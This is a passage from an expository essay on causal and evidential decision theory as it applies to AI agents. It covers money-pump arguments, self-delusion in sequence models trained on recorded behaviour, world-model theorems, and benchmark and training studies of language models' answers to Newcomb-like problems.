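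- **As she chooses,** the bookmaker offers her $1 to take the other side of the same contract, whether or not she bought it. By her causal calculation, the contract is now worth nothing with either act, so she accepts.

The two sides cancel out and she has lost $1. In her view, refusing the first deal wouldn't help, because if she expects to accept the second deal, buying the contract protects her against it.

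A causalist can answer that an agent who is certain she will take both boxes won't pay anything for the contract. Demski agrees and says that his argument doesn't apply to acts with a probability of 0. Whether it applies to a learner that explores depends on how the exploration works. If a random draw sometimes overrides the learner's choice, the learner can keep the contract for those rounds and sell it only in rounds when it would be worthless anyway, so it doesn't have a guaranteed loss.

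The argument also depends on the bets leaving the agent's choice unchanged. This was disputed in the comment about cosmic rays, since a bet that pays for going right could make going right the best choice. Demski responded by making the bets very small, which makes the guaranteed loss tiny too. The loss shrinks further as the act becomes less likely. He concludes only that CDT's expectations about possible acts should match the evidential ones, not that CDT is wrong.

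### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a single choice in which an agent that follows causal decision theory loses money on average. A seller offers the agent two boxes for $1 each, and the agent can buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the agent wouldn't buy. Her predictions are 75% accurate.

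If he buys a box, it contains the $3 only 25% of the time, so he loses 1 − 0.25 × 3 = $0.25 on average. Under EDT, he should walk away. But he knows that at least one box contains money, so he must have a credence of at least 1/2 that a particular one of them does. By the causal calculation, buying that box is worth at least 0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50, so he buys it, and he regrets the purchase as soon as he has paid.

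This becomes a guaranteed loss if the seller contacts him a day earlier, after making her prediction, and offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. He can't bind himself to refuse the boxes, and he expects to lose $0.25 when he buys one. So he pays the $0.20, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

In Newcomb's problem, two-boxers can say that the predictor rewards irrational people. That reply doesn't work here, because the buyer can decline to buy and lose nothing. Causalists have tried several other replies.

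**He could be unpredictable.** He would have to keep the seller from predicting his choice any better than chance. If she is right 60% of the time, she can put $2.20 in the boxes instead of $3. He then expects to gain at least $0.10 by buying, but loses $0.12 on average. A deterministic computer program can't be unpredictable to a seller who has its code. Tossing a coin would help if she couldn't foresee the result, but CDT never strictly prefers tossing a coin to taking the better box. The seller could also empty both boxes if she sees him toss one.

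**He could look for a stable choice.** Ahmed describes a similar case in which someone can press a button and then bet that a predictor foresaw what they did. Pressing loses $1 if the predictor foresaw it and gains $1 if not. The bet wins $0.50 if the prediction was right and loses $1.50 if it was wrong, so someone who presses and then bets is certain to lose $0.50. Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, replies that a causal decision theorist should consider only the options that still look best once she expects to take them, and choose the best of those. In Ahmed's case, she should leave the button alone and then bet, which earns $0.50. But buying either of the seller's boxes fails this test, because expecting to buy one makes the other look better. Walking away also fails, because someone who expects to walk away should think both boxes are full.

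**The buyer could be cautious.** *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated* (Solomon 2025) argues that in a closely related case, CDT recommends the risky option only to risk-neutral agents. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the buyer could use several probability distributions instead of one, and judge each box by the distribution that is worst for it. He would then refuse both boxes, but would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, where doing so is better on every distribution. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies a similar idea to learning agents, and claims that CDT and EDT both misrepresent the causal structure of Newcomb's problem.

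**EDT can also do worse than CDT.** *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) describes a game in which a player sees a coin land and announces "up" or "down". A demon that has predicted the player's strategy then guesses how the coin landed. Under EDT, the player says "up" for heads and "down" for tails, which reveals how the coin landed, and she earns 42 on average. Under Gallow's version of CDT, she always says "up", so the demon learns nothing from her announcement, and she earns 127 on average. Weatherson concludes that average winnings can't decide between the theories. This is a good reply to the argument that one-boxers get rich. But nobody in the demon's game pays to lose money, so it is a weaker reply to Oesterheld and Conitzer.

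The caution reply is the most promising, although it changes CDT more than its defenders might like. Oesterheld and Conitzer regard the case as devastating for standard CDT.

A bandit learner would do better than the standard causal buyer if it met the seller many times. If the seller correctly predicts 75% of its random draws, its average payoff from each box will approach −$0.25, and it will stop buying except to explore. If the seller knows only its probabilities, it can earn an average of $0.50 a round by buying each box half the time, because each box then contains the $3 half the time. But its averages fall only after it has lost some money, so they don't help the first time it meets the seller.

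## Agents trained on recorded behaviour

A bandit learner collects its own data, but many AI systems start from records of what others did. A language model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a large collection of text. The same method works for records of people driving, moving robot arms or pressing buttons. It produces a sequence model, which assigns a probability to each possible next item. The model can act by predicting what the recorded person would do and then doing it.

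Suppose a sequence model learns from the record of the operators who pressed whenever a lamp was lit, but the record doesn't mention the lamp. The operators pressed in half of all rounds, so the model presses with probability 0.5. Once it has pressed, it predicts a win with probability 0.74, the rate at which the operators' presses won, but its own presses will win only half the time.

### The prize and the frog

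Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this error a self-delusion and illustrate it with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and the two arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records leave out what the expert knew.

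The model predicts the expert very well. It can't tell which box the expert will open, but once he opens one, it correctly expects a prize. The trouble starts when the model chooses. Let θ be the box with the prize and *a* the box opened. The model draws box 1 at random and then treats its own act as it would treat the expert's:

P(θ = 1 | *a* = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1

The agent is now certain that the prize is in box 1, and it would have been just as certain about box 2 if it had drawn that instead. The correct probability is 1/2, because the draw had nothing to do with where the prize was.

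The remedy is to treat the model's own acts as interventions. This removes the factor P(*a* | θ), which describes how the expert's knowledge guided his choice:

P(θ | do(*a*)) = P(θ) = 1/2

P(prize | do(*a*)) = Σ P(prize | θ, *a*) × P(θ) = 1/2, summing over both values of θ

The model should still condition on anything it observes, such as a frog in the box it opened. It can learn from the effects of its acts, but not from the fact that it performed them.

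The error can compound over many rounds. Ortega and colleagues test this on a bandit with five arms. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each other arm 10% of the time. A model that doesn't know which arm is best starts by giving each arm a 0.2 probability of being the best. Suppose it pulls arm 3 and wins nothing.

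| Probability that arm 3 is best | Acts as evidence | Acts as interventions |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After pulling arm 3 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| After arm 3 pays nothing | 0.33 | 0.08 |

The model that treats its acts as evidence assigns a higher probability to arm 3 being the best after the arm has failed than before trying it. This model settled on a wrong arm in two of three sample runs of 20 rounds. The model that treats its acts as interventions kept trying different arms for longer, and it pulled the best arm in 14 of the 15 rounds that ended its three runs. Six runs are only an illustration, but the calculation explains the pattern.

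As with the operators' record, EDT doesn't recommend this mistake, so correcting it isn't enough to make the model follow causal decision theory.

The remedy also depends on the causal graph. If opening a box determined where the prize went, P(θ = 1 | do(*a* = 1)) would be 1.

### Correcting the error in training

Ortega and colleagues show how to train a model to make the correction. Their method, which they call counterfactual teaching, requires an expert. The model predicts what the expert would do and draws its own act from that prediction. The expert then reveals what he would have done, and the model's penalty depends on how much probability it gave to that act. The round continues from the act the model chose. In the box example, the model finds a frog about half the time, so it learns to assign probability 1/2 to a prize after its own choice.

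A fully trained model of this kind behaves as if it picked a hypothesis about the task at random, according to its current probabilities, and did what the expert would do if that hypothesis were true. This exploration strategy is called Thompson sampling, and under broad conditions it leads the model to the expert's policy.

Stored records can't replace the expert. If a record begins with the expert opening box 2 but the model draws box 1, the rest of the record no longer applies. Switching to one that begins with box 1 doesn't help, because the expert in that record may have known something different. A larger collection of records has the same problem, even if it contains every possible sequence. Ortega and colleagues left this question open and thought any solution would need assumptions about the hidden factors.

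They expected language models to have the same weakness, because people write text using knowledge that isn't in the text. If a model invents a claim and then treats it as part of the record, the claim becomes evidence of what a knowledgeable writer would have known. In their imagined example, a fast-food assistant keeps announcing cheeseburgers after the customer corrects it.

The error is small when the model can observe most of what guided the recorded person. A model that could see the machine's lamp would press when it was lit and win 74% of the time, as the operators did. Current language models also don't learn only by prediction. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic describes "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" after initial training on text. We therefore can't use tests of such models to find out what prediction alone would have taught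 them.

### Learning to experiment from records

A model can also learn from records how to experiment. Suppose operators on many different machines toss a coin in each of the first 20 rounds to decide whether to press, and then stick with whichever option has earned more. A model that imitates them will do the same on a new machine, and its first 20 rounds will serve the same purpose as the bandit learner's exploration. It needs no intervention formula, because its record includes everything that guided the operators' choices.

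Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, trained agents to imitate an expert who first experimented on a set of variables and then used the results to pursue a goal. When the agents later acted for themselves, they discovered and used causal links that had never appeared in their training data. Verbal explanations helped in more complicated settings, and language models could also generalise such strategies from a few examples that included explanations.

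This is a strong reply to the claim that a system trained only on records can't learn to act causally. But the agents could intervene when tested, so the result doesn't show that records alone can reveal what an untried act would do. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that confounding is still a challenge for passive learners, that active learning can be much more effective, and that it is an open question whether their method would work in practice without their simplifying assumptions.

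### What robust choices reveal

If an agent keeps choosing well as its environment changes, its choices must reflect what causes what. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a version of this for any agent, whatever its design or training. Their main theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The environment is a causal model, and the agent's decision doesn't influence the variables in it that help determine the agent's utility.
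- No single choice of policy is best however the environment's variables are distributed.
- The agent chooses optimally after a wide range of interventions on those variables, and it knows which intervention has taken place.

For almost all such environments, the agent's choices are enough to work out the causal graph and its probabilities. If the choices are only nearly optimal, they determine an approximate model.

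The button example shows why. Suppose someone sets the machine to its good state with probability *g* and tells the agent what *g* is. If pressing costs $25, it is worth 100 × (0.2 + 0.6*g*) − 25, or 60*g* − 5. Not pressing is worth 30, so a competent agent starts pressing when *g* is above 7/12, or about 0.58. An agent that relied on the operators' 74% and ignored the state would press at every value of *g*. By finding the value of *g* at which an agent switches, an observer learns something about how its choices depend on the state. The theorem combines many such tests.

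The theorem implies that a model that hasn't learned the correct causal graph will choose badly after some of the interventions, but not that a model trained on records has learned it. "Learned" here means only that the information in the graph can be recovered from the agent's choices. The agent needn't store or consult a graph.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens and colleagues (2025) prove a related result about agents that pursue many different goals. They assume that the agent can fully observe its environment, that it can get from any state to any other, and that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and act, and does not change over time. The agent must also come close to the best possible success rate on goals that take many steps. An observer can then estimate the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's policy. The estimates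 improve as the agent becomes more reliable and can handle longer goals.

The proof relies on giving the agent a choice between two goals, which a simple bet illustrates. Suppose an agent will press a button ten times and must first say whether it aims to win more than *k* times or at most *k* times. Apart from pressing the button, it can't influence the results. If each press wins with probability 0.5, it should choose "more than *k*" when *k* is 4 and "at most *k*" when *k* is 5. If each press wins with probability 0.8, it should switch between 7 and 8. The switching point therefore gives a rough estimate of the probability that a press wins.

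Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can choose optimally for the next step alone without learning the transition probabilities at all. For the next round, it needs to learn only that pressing is more likely to win than not pressing. It would make the same choice whether the probabilities were 0.5 and 0.3 or 0.9 and 0.1.

### Are these chances?

The probabilities in both theorems belong to the environment, so a realist can call them chances. However, an observer recovers predictions from the agent about what will happen if it acts, and an agent can have such predictions without representing them as chances.

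In the ten-press bet, an agent that gives equal credence to winning probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 switches between 4 and 5, just like an agent certain that the probability is 0.5, so the switching point alone can't distinguish them. Other bets can, because the uncertain agent should give at least eight wins a probability of about 34%, compared with 5% for the certain agent. But by de Finetti's theorem, even the uncertain agent needs no beliefs about chance.

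Richens and colleagues contrast their result with representation theorems such as Savage's, which find beliefs and utilities that fit an agent's preferences, whether or not the beliefs are accurate. The world-model theorem assumes that the agent succeeds in a real environment, so the probabilities recovered from the agent have to be approximately correct. It also assumes that the agent can observe the full state, which rules out hidden confounders. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that can't observe everything.

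*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that people use the term "world model" loosely. The term can refer to a simulator, a video generator or a policy that only implicitly contains information about the environment. A causal decision rule specifically needs predictions about what would follow each available act, including acts the agent rarely performs.

### Learning a coin's bias from examples

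Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tested one part of this directly in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They put flips of biased coins in language models' prompts and compared the models' predictions with Bayesian updating. Before seeing any flips, the models often favoured one side. Once they were shown flips, their predictions broadly followed the Bayesian pattern, and most deviations came from poor starting probabilities rather than faulty updating.

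The flips also outweighed explicit statements about the coin's bias. An agent certain of the stated bias would violate the principal principle by responding this way, because earlier flips are admissible evidence. But an agent can reasonably doubt a statement in a prompt. Suppose it is 99% sure that the chance of heads is 80%, as stated, and gives the remaining 1% to a chance of 20%. After two heads in ten flips, it should be only about 2% sure that the statement is true.

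Results for other kinds of evidence are mixed. Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025), in *Who is More Bayesian*, gave older ChatGPT models simple classification tasks that economists had used with people. GPT-3.5's decisions were 75% efficient, GPT-4's 93% and GPT-4o's 99%, compared with 96% for the human subjects. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, varied how informative and reliable the evidence was. The models responded well to true evidence but violated other Bayesian assumptions, and they weren't always accurate when they were highly confident.

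A correct prediction for the next coin flip doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Suppose one agent has seen 4 heads in 8 flips and another has seen 40 in 80. If both started with every possible bias equally likely, both give heads a probability of 0.5. After 12 heads in another 16 flips, the first should raise that probability to 0.65 and the second only to 0.54. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) uses this kind of difference to separate what a language model predicts from how much new evidence changes the prediction. It adds 8, 16 or 32 new flips to an existing record. *BayesBench* (2026) instead tracks predictions across a conversation in which flips arrive one at a time or in batches.

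Even perfect performance on these tests wouldn't show that a model believes in chances or can choose actions by their causal effects. The model only observes the coin and takes no action, so the tests can't show whether it would confuse an action's causes with its effects.

### Knowing the theory and choosing by it

Newcomb-like problems do test choice, but three abilities are easy to confuse here. A model may be able to state what CDT recommends, choose what CDT recommends, or reach that choice by a causal calculation, and none of these guarantees the others.

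The most widely used test is a dataset that Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues introduced in 2024, now called DTBench. It separates questions about what a theory implies from questions about what one ought to do. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gives examples of both types. One, which has a correct answer, asks whether Alice should wear a sleep mask before playing a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Another asks whether to cooperate with an exact copy of oneself, which depends on one's decision theory.

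Current models do very well on the capability questions, which have correct answers. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the 407 questions right, while Epoch AI puts random guessing at 40%. So ignorance of CDT probably doesn't explain why these models often reject its advice.

*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal check from early 2026, asked seven models for their own answer to Newcomb's problem. All seven took one box. When the prize in the opaque box fell from $1,000,000 to $1,001, only DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to two. If the predictor is 99% accurate, the evidential calculation for this version is:

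One box: 0.99 × $1,001 ≈ $991

Two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 ≈ $1,010

DeepSeek's switch therefore agrees with EDT as well as CDT. Grok 4 calculated nearly the same figures but still took one box, so its choice followed neither theory. The other models may have assumed a perfect predictor, in which case one-boxing is worth $1 more under EDT.

Six of the models also answered a version of the smoking problem, and all six chose to smoke, as CDT recommends. One-boxing and smoking together fit functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed. Under FDT, an agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. The same two choices also fit EDT with the tickle defence. A few answers from each model, with no controls for wording, aren't enough evidence to distinguish between these explanations.

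DTBench doesn't easily distinguish between them either. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a blog post on Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, reports that capability and agreement with EDT's answers are closely related among Anthropic's models. Yet when asked directly, Opus 4.7 says it doesn't endorse EDT. In comments on the post, researchers who worked on the dataset explain that EDT and FDT nearly always agree on its questions. Some questions also measure other attitudes. One asks whether an AI assistant *must* warn a programmer that her learning method will lead to CDT-like behaviour. Opus 4.7 answered "no" every time, which counts as the CDT answer but could just reflect a view about an assistant's duties.

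### Training a model towards CDT

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin* describes a more controlled experiment, in which researchers changed a model's choices and then checked what else had changed. They used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. If both copies cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1.

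The training scored each of 16 responses to the same prompt by its average result against the other 15. If 8 cooperate and 8 defect, each cooperator meets 7 cooperators and 8 defectors, while each defector meets 8 cooperators and 7 defectors.

Cooperate: (7 × 1 + 8 × (−1)) / 15 ≈ −0.07

Defect: (8 × 2 + 7 × 0) / 15 ≈ 1.07

The group's average is 0.5, so training makes defection more likely, although everyone would do better if all 16 cooperated. The scoring compares acts while holding the other responses fixed, as CDT does. This is another example of Oesterheld's point that an agent can acquire the decision theory built into its score.

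After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory as it was before training. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. Kimi answered yes in 18 of 20 samples when asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, compared with none before training. The setting was artificial, and the researchers claim only that such an effect is possible, but the result is good evidence that training a model's choices can change which decision theory its answers favour.

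It is much weaker evidence about how the model calculates. In one sample from before training had its main effects, Kimi first noted that defecting is better whatever the copy does. It then argued that identical copies will choose alike, considered whether random sampling might separate them, guessed that the puzzle was meant to encourage cooperation, and cooperated. Several of these considerations could have produced the choice, and written reasoning may omit some of the computation behind it.

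*Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) examines models' internal states for information about causal questions. The two prompts in each of its 49 pairs contain the same evidence but ask about different causal claims, only one of which the evidence bears on. For example, randomly assigned reminder letters might help show the effect of installing a smart meter, but the same evidence may not answer a question about another causal pathway. Readouts of the internal states distinguished the cases with a balanced accuracy of about 0.65 and classified both prompts correctly in only 18 to 21 of the pairs. The internal states therefore carry some information about which causal question the evidence addresses. To show that a model uses this information to choose, researchers would have to alter it and see whether the model's choices changed as a causal rule predicts.
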